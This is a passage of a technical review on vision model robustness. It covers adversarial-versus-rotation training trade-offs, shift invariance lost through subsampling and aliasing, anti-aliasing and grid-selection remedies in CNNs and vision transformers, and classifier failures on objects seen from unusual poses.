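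Sun and colleagues found that training against pixel-level attacks seems to conflict strongly with robustness to rotations, shifts and related changes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average accuracy under these changes from 57.3% to 18.9%, but raised it under flow distortions from 9.3% to 72.3%. They saw the same pattern on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Their explanation is that models trained against pixel-level or flow attacks rely on a sparse set of pixels around an object's outline, while models trained on rotations use pixels spread more widely over the image.

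However, the rotation half of this finding is doubtful because Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for damaging rotations. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search shows a similar fall, from 62.7% to 33.2%, but their full grid search shows a small rise. Pixel training may make gradients more useful for finding damaging rotations, so that the search finds more of the failures that already existed.

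Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using random rotations, up to a full half turn either way. As they increased the budget in pixel training, the models' answers became less consistent under rotation and shift. As they trained other models on larger rotations, the average pixel-level change needed to alter a label shrank. Both trends support a conflict, but the accuracies for one CIFAR-10 network suggest that it is modest:

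| Training (accuracy, %) | Untouched | Pixel-level attack, 8/255 | Random rotation up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotations only | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel-level attacks only | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Both together | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Pixel training alone lowered accuracy under random rotation by less than one point, although it lowered accuracy on untouched images by almost 13. Training on both together lowered accuracy under pixel-level attack by 12 points, but accuracy on untouched images fell even more. The share of correct answers that survived the attack rose slightly, from 56% to 60%. Much of the loss from combining the two was therefore in ordinary accuracy, and gradually raising the difficulty recovered part of it. Training on one and then the other did not work, because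 the later round erased the benefit of the earlier training.

Training for robustness to both attacks reduced accuracy even less when the rotations and pixel changes were smaller. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on whichever of the two attacks was more damaging for each image. Its accuracy was 69.6% under pixel-level attack and 75.2% under rotation and shift, compared with 71.0% and 82.5% for models trained only on the attack being tested. This trade-off is real but much weaker than in the toy problem, where robustness to one attack nearly ruled out robustness to the other.

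Designing a network to ignore shifts may also make it less robust to pixel-level attacks. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) starts with a classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. If the score must stay the same under every cyclic shift, all the weights must be equal, so the classifier can use only the image's average brightness. If two classes differ in average brightness by four levels, changing every pixel by just over two levels would make the classifier mistake one class for the other. That change is well inside the 8/255 budget. The paper extends the argument to very wide neural networks in some simple cases. Practical networks can use other information, so the size of the effect in them has to be measured.

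### Both changes at once

An attacker can combine pixel-level changes with rotations and shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues did this, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. The combined loss can also be larger than the sum, as in Rowe and colleagues' results. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on pixel-level attacks, rotations and shifts, and combinations of the two. It lost 29.7 points of accuracy to the pixel-level attack and 7.6 to the worst rotation and shift, but 43.4 to the combination. A similar MNIST model lost 3.5 and 5.1 points to the separate attacks and about 23 to the combination. These figures may understate the possible loss, because the attack chose a damaging rotation before altering the pixels, and a different rotation might have left the image more vulnerable to the pixel changes.

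Tramèr and Boneh limited the combined strength of the two attacks, so an attacker who used 40% of the allowed rotation and shift could use only 60% of the allowed pixel change. Their MNIST model, trained on both kinds of attack, had 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who could use either one at full strength. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine weakened versions of both.

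## Why can a one-pixel shift change a network's answer?

A one-pixel shift can change a convolutional network's answer, even though the network's design suggests it shouldn't. The network applies the same filters at every position, so their responses should move with the image. Many networks then average each filter's responses over all positions, so the label should stay the same, apart from small effects at the edges.

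### How often the answer changes

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four kinds of image pair that differ by a one-pixel shift or enlargement. For the "crop" pairs, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally. For the next two kinds, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a larger background that was either black or a smooth continuation of the photograph's colours, and moved it one pixel. For the fourth, they left the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it from 100 to 101 pixels.

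The table shows two of the four tests for five of the networks. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply trained networks.

| Images whose label changed (%) | Crop | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

The often-quoted 30% comes from small photographs on an artificial background. Under ordinary cropping, these networks changed their answer for 5% to 14% of images. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the embedded photograph from about 100 to about 220 pixels, the rate for the more modern networks fell from roughly 30% to 10%. They think the networks had learned to tolerate shifts mainly in pictures framed like their training photographs. The two ResNet-50s share a design, but one changed its answer twice as often as the other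 under cropping, so design alone does not determine the rate.

Some of these changes could be switches between two nearly tied labels. To check, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top label changed. For the Keras ResNet-50, it changed by an average of 5.8 percentage points under cropping and 9.3 on the black background, which is too much for near-ties to explain all the label changes.

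### Keeping every second position

The argument that the label cannot change leaves out a step called subsampling. At several points, a typical convolutional network keeps only every second row and column of its responses. This "stride" of two cuts the number of positions to a quarter, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. But the network always keeps the same positions, so shifting the image can move a response to one that is discarded.

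Suppose a filter detects a dog's eye and gives a response of 1 where the eye is centred and 0 everywhere else. Along one row of the image, the network keeps only the responses at positions 2, 4 and 6. The table shows the responses when the eye is at position 4 and after it moves to position 5.

| Step | Eye at position 4 | Eye at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses at positions 2 to 6 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
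| Keep positions 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 0 (total 1) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Blur first with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Then keep positions 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1/2, 0 (total 1/2) | 0, 1/4, 1/4 (total 1/2) |
| Subtract 0.3, set negatives to zero | 0, 0.2, 0 (total 0.2) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |

Without the blur, moving the eye by one pixel removes it from the network's description. Blurring first keeps the total the same, because half of every response lands on even positions and half on odd ones. In the last row the total changes with the shift again, because these networks ordinarily subtract a threshold and then set negative results to zero (the second operation is called ReLU), which affects a single value of 1/2 differently from two values of 1/4. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider blur, and another in which even an ideal blur fails.

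This distortion is called aliasing. If a row of responses alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every second value gives either all zeros or all ones, so fine stripes turn into a flat surface. Aliasing also makes wheels appear to spin backwards in films. Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, a grid needs at least two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern, but strided layers routinely take fewer.

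The strides also multiply, so after five strides of two, the calculation lines up again only when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor for InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured how the responses inside a VGG network with five downsampling steps change when the image shifts. Before the first step, the responses moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only for shifts of an even number of pixels, and each further step doubled that spacing. The pattern can also appear in the final answers. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, the accuracy of modified VGG networks peaked at shifts that matched the stride and dipped in between.

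Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the responses at various depths of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and the rate rose with depth. Deeper layers come after more ReLU steps as well as more subsampling, so this test can't show which of the two is responsible. They tested subsampling more directly by removing it from a network that classified small CIFAR-10 images. That network was fully invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the ordinary one, at around 80%. Doing the same for large photographs would take too much computation, because removing five strides of two would leave the last layers with 1,024 times as many positions to process.

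### When subsampling does no harm

Azulay and Weiss proved that subsampling preserves the total under a certain condition. Let r(x) be the filter's response at position x, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the kept positions. They call the response "shiftable" if a fixed rule can fill in all the missing values from the kept ones:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B gives the weight of a kept value at a given distance. By the sampling theorem, this is possible when the grid is fine enough for the finest pattern in r. The claim is that the total of the kept values then stays the same when the image shifts. To prove it, add up both sides over all positions:

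Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

K is the sum of the weights, which is the same for every kept position. A shift only moves the full set of responses, so the left side does not change. The total on the right therefore cannot change either.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with the dog's eye, the totals agree even though no single rule B rebuilds both blurred rows from their kept values. The condition is also hard to meet because it has to hold at every subsampling step. Each ReLU can add new fine detail after a blur has removed the old, so blurring the photograph once at the start is not enough.

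### Blurring before each step

Zhang proposed blurring before every subsampling step. He noticed that max-pooling, which many networks use to shrink their responses, first takes the larger of neighbouring values at every position and then keeps every second result. Only the second step causes trouble, so he put the blur between the two. In his example, ordinary max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but gives 1, 1, 1, 1 if the row is shifted by one position. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ but have the same total.

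On ImageNet, blurs of increasing width raised the consistency of ResNet-50 by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy on untouched photographs by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring discards information.

The ReLU steps keep the blur from guaranteeing a stable answer. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small embedded photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines the filter by adapting the strength of the blur to the content at each location, and *Frequency Pooling* (2021) keeps only the low frequencies, but a later ReLU can still add fine detail in both designs.

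### Letting the content choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, left the aliasing in place and changed which positions the network keeps. A stride of two can keep odd or even rows and odd or even columns, which gives four possible grids. A standard network always uses the same grid, while their network computes all four and keeps the one whose values have the largest overall magnitude. A one-pixel shift only changes which grid holds which values, so the network still selects the same values, though their positions may change. Applying a ReLU afterward doesn't change this, because it acts on identical numbers.

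This guarantees the same output for every circular shift by whole pixels, apart from rare ties between grids. The guarantee comes from the design, so it holds even before training. On ImageNet, the consistency of ResNet-18 under circular shifts rose from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%.

The grid-choosing network's consistency also holds for unfamiliar images, where a learned tolerance of shifts tends to fail. On CIFAR-10 pictures turned upside down, the consistency of a network with strong blurring fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, while the grid-choosing network stayed at 100%. The grid-choosing network labelled only 44.8% of those pictures correctly, though, so it often repeated the same wrong label when a picture was shifted.

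Without wrap-around, the advantage shrank. When Chaman and Dokmanić repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ordinary padding and crops, ResNet-18 was consistent 90.8% of the time in its standard form and 95.1% with the chosen grid. Strong blurring alone also reached 95.1%, so the guarantee by itself gave no improvement over blurring in this test. Combining the two raised consistency to 96.3%.

### Shifts of less than a pixel

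A moving camera rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels, and a half-pixel shift produces values that were on none of the four grids. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) therefore returned to removing the aliasing, this time including the aliasing that ReLU and similar functions create.

ReLU bends sharply at zero, and a sharp corner contains arbitrarily fine detail that no finite grid can hold. Squaring a pattern, by contrast, at most doubles its highest frequency. Michaeli and colleagues replaced the usual function with a polynomial,

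a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

whose coefficients the network learns. Before applying it, the network recomputes its responses on a finer grid, which leaves room for the new detail. It then removes whatever is too fine for the original grid and returns to that grid. The result is a guarantee for all circular shifts, including fractions of a pixel, as long as the shifted image follows from the original by ideal interpolation.

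The table compares the accuracy of three versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet. The last column gives accuracy under the worst circular shift from a grid with half-pixel steps.

| Version (%) | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 73.7 |
| Chosen grid | 82.1 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 79.7 |
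| Alias-free | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 |

The alias-free version loses about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to a change in how the network rescales its responses. It is also slower. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4, although faster code might narrow both gaps.

Circular shifts can occur in real images. When an object moves across a uniform background, as in many medical images, the result looks the same as a circular shift, and a panoramic camera's image wraps around. For ordinary photographs, no design can guarantee complete invariance, because a shift may move the object out of the frame. When Michaeli and colleagues moved a cropping window by up to ten pixels, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the standard version's and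 2 points higher than the grid-choosing version's.

### Patches as one large stride

A vision transformer subsamples in one large step. Cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applying the same formula to each is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels leave the contents of the patches intact. Shifman and Weiss slid a picture sideways and found that DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, assigned the correct category a probability that swung up and down. They attributed this to the patches.

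Even a shift by a whole patch can matter, because most vision transformers add a code to each patch that marks its position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that cutting the image into patches and adding position codes both break equivariance. Attention among all the patches preserves it, because reordering the patches only reorders the results in the same way.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of a chosen grid to transformers. The networks score every possible offset of the patch grid, select one using a score that does not depend on the shift, and measure the distance between patches as if the image wrapped around. For four ImageNet models, consistency under circular shifts rose from 87–90% to practically 100%. With realistic crops it rose by less than one point, for example from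 92.4% to 93.2% for Swin. The modified models processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second.

Michaeli and Soudry also tried to handle fractional shifts, which cause problems for attention itself. Standard attention compares every patch with every other and uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one. When the image moves by part of a patch, the patch descriptions change, and softmax distorts that change.

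Their Alias-Free ViT compares features instead of patches. Let K and V be two tables that the network computes from the image, with a row for each position n and a column for each feature. The comparison is

(KᵀV)ᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kₙᵢ Vₙⱼ

A circular shift moves both columns together, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. A fractional shift changes the terms but not the sum, as long as the columns are free of aliasing. The network multiplies a third table, Q, by weights computed from these sums. The weights stay fixed and Q moves with the image, so the output does too. The network Michaeli and Soudry built pairs K with Q in the sum, but the same argument applies. They also dropped the position codes. They replaced the single stride of 16 with several smaller ones, each after a filter, because one filter strong enough for a stride of 16 would have erased most of the detail.

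The small version was 81.8% accurate on untouched photographs, almost level with the ordinary XCiT. Under the worst circular shift of up to six pixels, its accuracy fell by half a point, compared with 11 points for XCiT. Its consistency under half-pixel shifts was 99.4%, up from 89.8%. Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard activation function, so this robustness was measured but is not guaranteed. Polynomial activations would have come closer to exact invariance, but they reduced the tiny version's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Training the small model took 487 hours instead of 69.

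Another option needs less compute and leaves the trained model unchanged. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) runs the model with the patch grid at several offsets, then realigns the predictions and averages them. Each offset requires one more run.

### New pixels at the edge

When the camera turns slightly, a column of new pixels enters the image. The column makes up less than half a percent of an image 224 pixels wide, but the guarantees for circular shifts no longer apply. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that differences at the border grow and spread inward from layer to layer, even in a network without subsampling. The new pixels can also change which grid has the largest magnitude.

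Shifman and Weiss measured the effect by moving a cropping window over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the object stayed visible in every crop. They checked whether the label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift. They also tested the model's internal description of each picture, a list of several hundred numbers or more that other programs can use. They searched about 1,300 other pictures of the same category for the one with the most similar description, called the nearest neighbour, and checked whether the search found the same picture after the shift. OpenCLIP in the table is a public version of CLIP trained on two billion pairs of images and captions.

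| Unchanged under the worst one-pixel shift (%) | Label | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, large | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 97.3 | 89.8 |

DINOv2's two figures differ by 31 points because the tests divide up the same descriptions differently. Each label covers a large region, and training pushes most pictures well away from its borders, so a small movement rarely changes the label. The nearest-neighbour test divides a single category among 1,300 pictures. Many of these, such as photographs of golf balls, have similar descriptions, so a tiny movement can change which one is closest.

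Shifman and Weiss use the second test to estimate that such a shift markedly alters about 40% of descriptions. That infers a lot from the test, which detects a change of rank but doesn't measure how far the description moved. Swapping one golf ball for an almost equally similar one doesn't harm a classifier, but it could matter to an image search or another system built on the same description. Both figures are also worst cases. After a single random one-pixel shift, DINOv2 kept its label for 97.6% of images and its nearest neighbour for 84.8%.

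### Choosing the crop before recognition

Shifman and Weiss's remedy works with any trained classifier. Their program scores every 140-by-140-pixel crop of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, using only the pixels inside the crop. It passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier, and that crop must also score higher than its eight immediate neighbours. After a small shift, nearly all the crops still appear in the picture with the same pixels, so their scores don't change. If the same crop still has the highest score, the classifier receives an identical input and gives the same answer.

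The score does not need to locate the object. One version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after a division. Another uses a filter that responds to large blobs. The two versions performed about equally well.

Consistency can fail only when the winning crop lies so near the edge that some shifts remove it, or when a crop that has just entered the picture outscores it. For a picture n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, there are m = n − k + 1 crop positions in each direction. Counting all the shifted versions together, there are (m + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (m − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any of them, every version selects the same crop with a probability of at least

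((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91.0%. The actual figures are higher because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. With the blob filter, DINOv2 kept the same label under the worst one-pixel shift for 98.8% of images and the same nearest neighbour for 95.1%.

A crop of this size leaves out 61% of the picture, which lowers accuracy. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, and the large ConvNeXt's fell from 83.5% to 78.9%. Larger crops would reduce accuracy less but leave fewer positions to choose from, which weakens the bound.

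The protection also weakens as the shift grows. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the bound is only 42.3%, and DINOv2 kept its label for 89.5% of images with crop selection and 84.2% without it. The argument covers only whole-pixel shifts because it relies on crops that reappear pixel for pixel, and a fractional shift or a small rotation changes the values inside every crop.

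## Why do models fail on familiar objects seen from unusual angles?

Blurring a network's responses, or choosing the sampling grid based on the image's content, can keep the answer stable when a flat picture shifts. Neither method helps with a bus lying on its roof, because the camera records surfaces that are hidden when the bus is upright, and the network must have learned that those surfaces belong to a bus. The shortage of such views in training photographs is probably only part of the explanation, because networks also make errors after training on views from all directions equally often, sometimes when the camera moves only slightly.

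### Random poses of thirty objects

The fire truck that Inception-v3 labelled "school bus" was one of 30 objects that Alcorn and colleagues tested. They bought about 100 computer models of real things and kept the 30 most realistic, including a jeep, a traffic light and an umbrella, all from ImageNet categories. Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were not hard to recognise.

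They then placed the objects at random. Each of the three rotation angles could take any value in a full circle, the object's centre could lie anywhere in the frame, and its depth varied over 28 units. One million poses under each of three light settings gave three million pictures per object, all on a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of these pictures correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella.

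Many of the pictures showed the object poorly. Only the object's centre had to be inside the frame, so a nearby object could extend far beyond the edges. The ordinary views put the camera 4, 6 or 8 units away, so in most of the random poses the object was farther away and looked smaller than in any ordinary view. Correct answers clustered at the near end of the distance range. The 97% error rate therefore covers a very wide range of poses and is a poor guide to how often a photographer would encounter an error.

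ImageNet's narrow categories also made the task harder. The eight objects with an accuracy below 1% were all road vehicles, such as the minivan, the minibus and the pickup, and ImageNet has separate categories for similar vehicles. A minivan and a minibus may be impossible to tell apart from below or from far away. But most of the errors can't have been confusions of this kind, because the median object received 240 different wrong labels, even counting only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7.

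A smaller experiment by Alcorn and colleagues helps separate the effect of angle from those of size and framing. They repeated the random search with three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, and the network mislabelled only 4% to 5% of the pictures. It mislabelled 47% of the pictures of a volleyball and 48% of those of a ping-pong ball, often with sensible mistakes such as "golf ball". Distance and bad framing alone evidently don't necessarily make the network fail, although a soccer ball's black and white pattern may be easier to recognize at a small size than the details of a jeep.

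To test how much a pose could change before the model made an error, they took 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and gave one of the six pose numbers 100 new random values, holding the other five fixed. The typical smallest change that caused an error was 10.31 degrees for a turn to the left or right, 8.02 degrees for a tip forwards or backwards, and 9.17 degrees for a sideways lean. The starting poses came from the random search, not from ordinary views, and many were probably near the edge of a small region of correct answers, so the result does not mean that a model usually fails on the front view of a bus after tipping it eight degrees. The test could also easily have missed errors caused by smaller changes, because 100 random values in a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average.

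The errors also carried over to other models, though the most quoted figures are weak evidence of that. Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses of each object from those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses that had fooled Inception-v3 barely raised its error rate.

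YOLOv3, a program that locates and names objects, learned from a different collection of photographs than Inception-v3. In a test covering 13 objects, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had confidently got right. This suggests that some poses are hard for both models, whichever photographs they learned from.

Models can make the same errors on real footage. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from unusual angles, and found frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

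### Larger networks and larger collections

A fairer test keeps the object large and centred. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 17 objects this way on three backgrounds, turning each about one axis at a time in steps of two degrees. The 38 networks they tested were 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points less accurate on unusual poses than on poses within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points. That loss is serious but much smaller than the near-total failure of 2018. Part of the difference comes from better networks and part from the easier test.

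The amount of training data mattered more than the network's design. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs did about equally badly, and worse than networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with 14 million. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, lost the least accuracy, 14.5 points.

More training images did not always produce better results, however. A network with about a seventh as many parameters, trained by the same method on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks trained on ImageNet-21k. The SWAG models were trained on 3.6 billion images and still did not beat Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of the images, while SWAG's included only crops and mirror images.

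All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the picture plane, not when it was upside down. Rarity in the training photographs doesn't easily explain this by itself, since trucks standing on end are hardly rarer than trucks on their roofs. The difference is probably because an upside-down truck keeps much of its familiar outline, while a truck standing on end has its roof or underside facing the camera. How closely a view resembles the training pictures seems to matter, as well as whether that exact view was among them.

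Losses also accumulated when the object changed in more than one way. Turning the objects about all three axes at once cost another 6 to 16.5 points, and making them smaller as well brought the total loss to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result:

P(correct, turned and shrunk) ≈ P(correct, turned) × P(correct, shrunk)

If the accuracies multiply, a network that is right 80% of the time under each of two changes would be right only 64% of the time under both. If the same rule held for further changes, accuracy under five of them together would be 33%. Tests that vary one thing at a time would then overestimate performance in a street or a kitchen, where distance, angle and lighting all vary together.

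Some of the errors were reasonable. The best network mistook a hammerhead shark for another shark when its head was out of sight, as a person would. It also mistook a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. People presumably would not make that mistake, although they do take longer to name objects that are not upright.

The average loss was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on frames from Common Objects in 3D, a set of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on both. Someone walking around a chair seldom films it from underneath, so the videos contain few of the poses that reduced accuracy the most in the renderings. For many uses, the videos are also closer to what a camera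 would record.

### Pose compared with other changes

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) compared pose with other changes in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They rendered more than seven million pictures of 2,700 objects in 54 categories. Each object had a standard pose, position, size, background and lighting colour, which they could vary separately. They taught 11 pretrained models the 54 categories from the standard pictures, then tested them on new objects. In one version they trained only a new final layer, and in the other they trained all the weights.

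| Average loss of accuracy (points) | Final layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how easily ordinary training can imitate each change. A program can shift a photograph sideways or tint it during training, but it can't turn a photographed chair around. The small loss from lighting applies only to changes in colour, not to shadows or the direction of a lamp.

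Training all the layers raised accuracy on the standard pictures from 72.3% to 82.7%, but it also increased the drop in accuracy when the pose changed. The models' earlier training had included many views, and fine-tuning them on one standard pose apparently undid some of what they had learned.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe models first trained on ImageNet-21k as substantially more robust than those first trained on ImageNet, but their results for pose support a weaker claim. Across the four designs tested with both datasets, starting with ImageNet-21k, which has about twelve times as many photographs, reduced the average loss from pose by roughly three points, regardless of how the final training was done. For one vision transformer with all layers trained, the loss did not shrink. Abbas and Deny saw a larger benefit from data, but their best networks were trained on 20 times more images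 than ImageNet-21k contains and had no final round of training on a single pose.

### Views that hide the object

Some views are hard because the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the object. A painting seen exactly from the side looks like a thin line, but moving the camera slightly makes it recognizable again. Vision researchers call such views accidental.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tried to separate accidental views from views that are merely unfamiliar. They studied nine foundation models, large general-purpose networks whose descriptions of an image other programs can use. For each view v of an object they computed

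instability(v) = average of d(f(v), f(u)) over the neighbouring views u

where f(v) is the model's description of the view and d is the distance between two descriptions. They called the 3% of views with the highest scores unstable, and then sorted these automatically into accidental and unfamiliar ones.

On rendered household products, CLIP had the right category among its five best guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of unfamiliar ones and 3.0% of accidental ones. On real videos from Common Objects in 3D, its first guess was right for 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of unfamiliar ones and 48.4% of accidental ones. The comparison is less clear for the videos because some of the unstable frames were out of focus or had something in front of the object.

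The unfamiliar views varied more between models than the accidental ones. For an average pair of models, only 12% of the views that either one flagged as unfamiliar were flagged by both, compared with 52% for accidental views. Geometry determines which views are accidental, so they are the same for every model, while which views are unfamiliar depends on a model's training data. Michalkiewicz and colleagues mention a mattress that looked like a closed laptop from the front, probably because the training data showed laptops from that angle more often than mattresses. This pattern fits the missing-views explanation but doesn't test it cleanly, because the models also differed in design and the automatic sorting agreed with a human judge on which views were accidental only 78.3% of the time.

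Newer encoders still lose accuracy as the camera moves around an object, but the best lose it slowly. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven encoders in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, using a task that requires no further training. They stored each encoder's descriptions of image patches from one viewing angle, together with the category each patch belonged to. They then labelled every patch of a new view using the 30 most similar stored patches.

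The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over 15 kinds of object and the background. With stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, scored 0.81 on the angles in between. With only the 0-degree view stored, it scored 0.77 on angles up to 90 degrees. With the same change, another encoder, TIPS, fell from 0.67 to 0.46. The performance of all seven encoders fell fastest over the first small changes of angle, which is evidence against the idea that models cope with modest turns and fail only on extreme ones.

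The losses can be much larger for robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which these models' success rate fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera's viewpoint changed, and attributes the drop to their tendency to overfit the viewpoints used in training. Recognition may be only part of the problem. When the camera moves, a cup appears in a different part of the image, but the arm must still reach to the same place, so the model has to work out the new relation between image and movement rather than just ignore the change.

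### The views that photographers choose

When people photograph an object such as a bus, they usually stand in front of it, hold the camera level and put the object in the middle. Alcorn and colleagues blame part of the failure on this habit, often called photographer's bias, because ImageNet and similar collections consist of pictures that people chose to take.

*Corner Cases* (2025) describes an experiment in which earlier researchers cut zoomed-in crops from different parts of each picture and gave them to a classifier. The central crop gave the highest accuracy even on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections that researchers use to test models on unusual pictures. A benchmark can therefore vary the object or the scene and still keep the photographer's habit of putting the object in the center.

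Random cropping during training does not fix failures on unusual angles, because the tolerance it teaches is mostly limited to images similar to the training photographs. Azulay and Weiss argue this for shifts. Cropping also cannot add views that the training set lacks, such as a bus on its roof.

Alcorn and colleagues searched ImageNet for the missing views. For each of a random selection of misclassified poses, they used AlexNet to find the five most similar images among the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the same category, and none showed a similar pose. But AlexNet mislabels nearly all such poses, so it might not have matched a rendering of an overturned bus with a photograph of one, even if the collection had included it. Counting the poses in the photographs by eye, or with a program built to estimate them, would have been a stronger test.

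### When only some objects vary

Nobody can photograph every object from every side, so it matters whether a network that has seen chairs from all angles can recognize sofas from new angles. In training their models, Ibrahim and colleagues varied half of the objects in 27 of the 54 categories and showed the other 27 categories only in their standard form.

The models did worse on the unvaried categories than they had when nothing varied in training. With all layers trained, the gap between varied and unvaried categories averaged 50 points, and for pose it was 60. The most striking change was for lighting colour, from 3.2 points to 49.7. The earlier figures measured a different gap, so the two sets are not quite comparable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an artefact. Only categories very similar to a varied one did better.

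Partial variation may have done harm because a tint is good evidence of an object's category if only 27 categories ever appear in tinted light during training. A network that learns this will mislabel tinted pictures from the other 27. Ibrahim and colleagues saw something similar when every category varied but only 5% of the objects did. The losses from position and lighting colour were near 40 points, compared with about 5 and 2 without any variation. These losses shrank as more objects varied, and for some kinds of change they were small once half the objects did.

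Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on unusual poses of 30 objects. Its error rate on those objects fell to 6.7%, but it still mislabelled 89.2% of the poses of seven other objects from the same categories.

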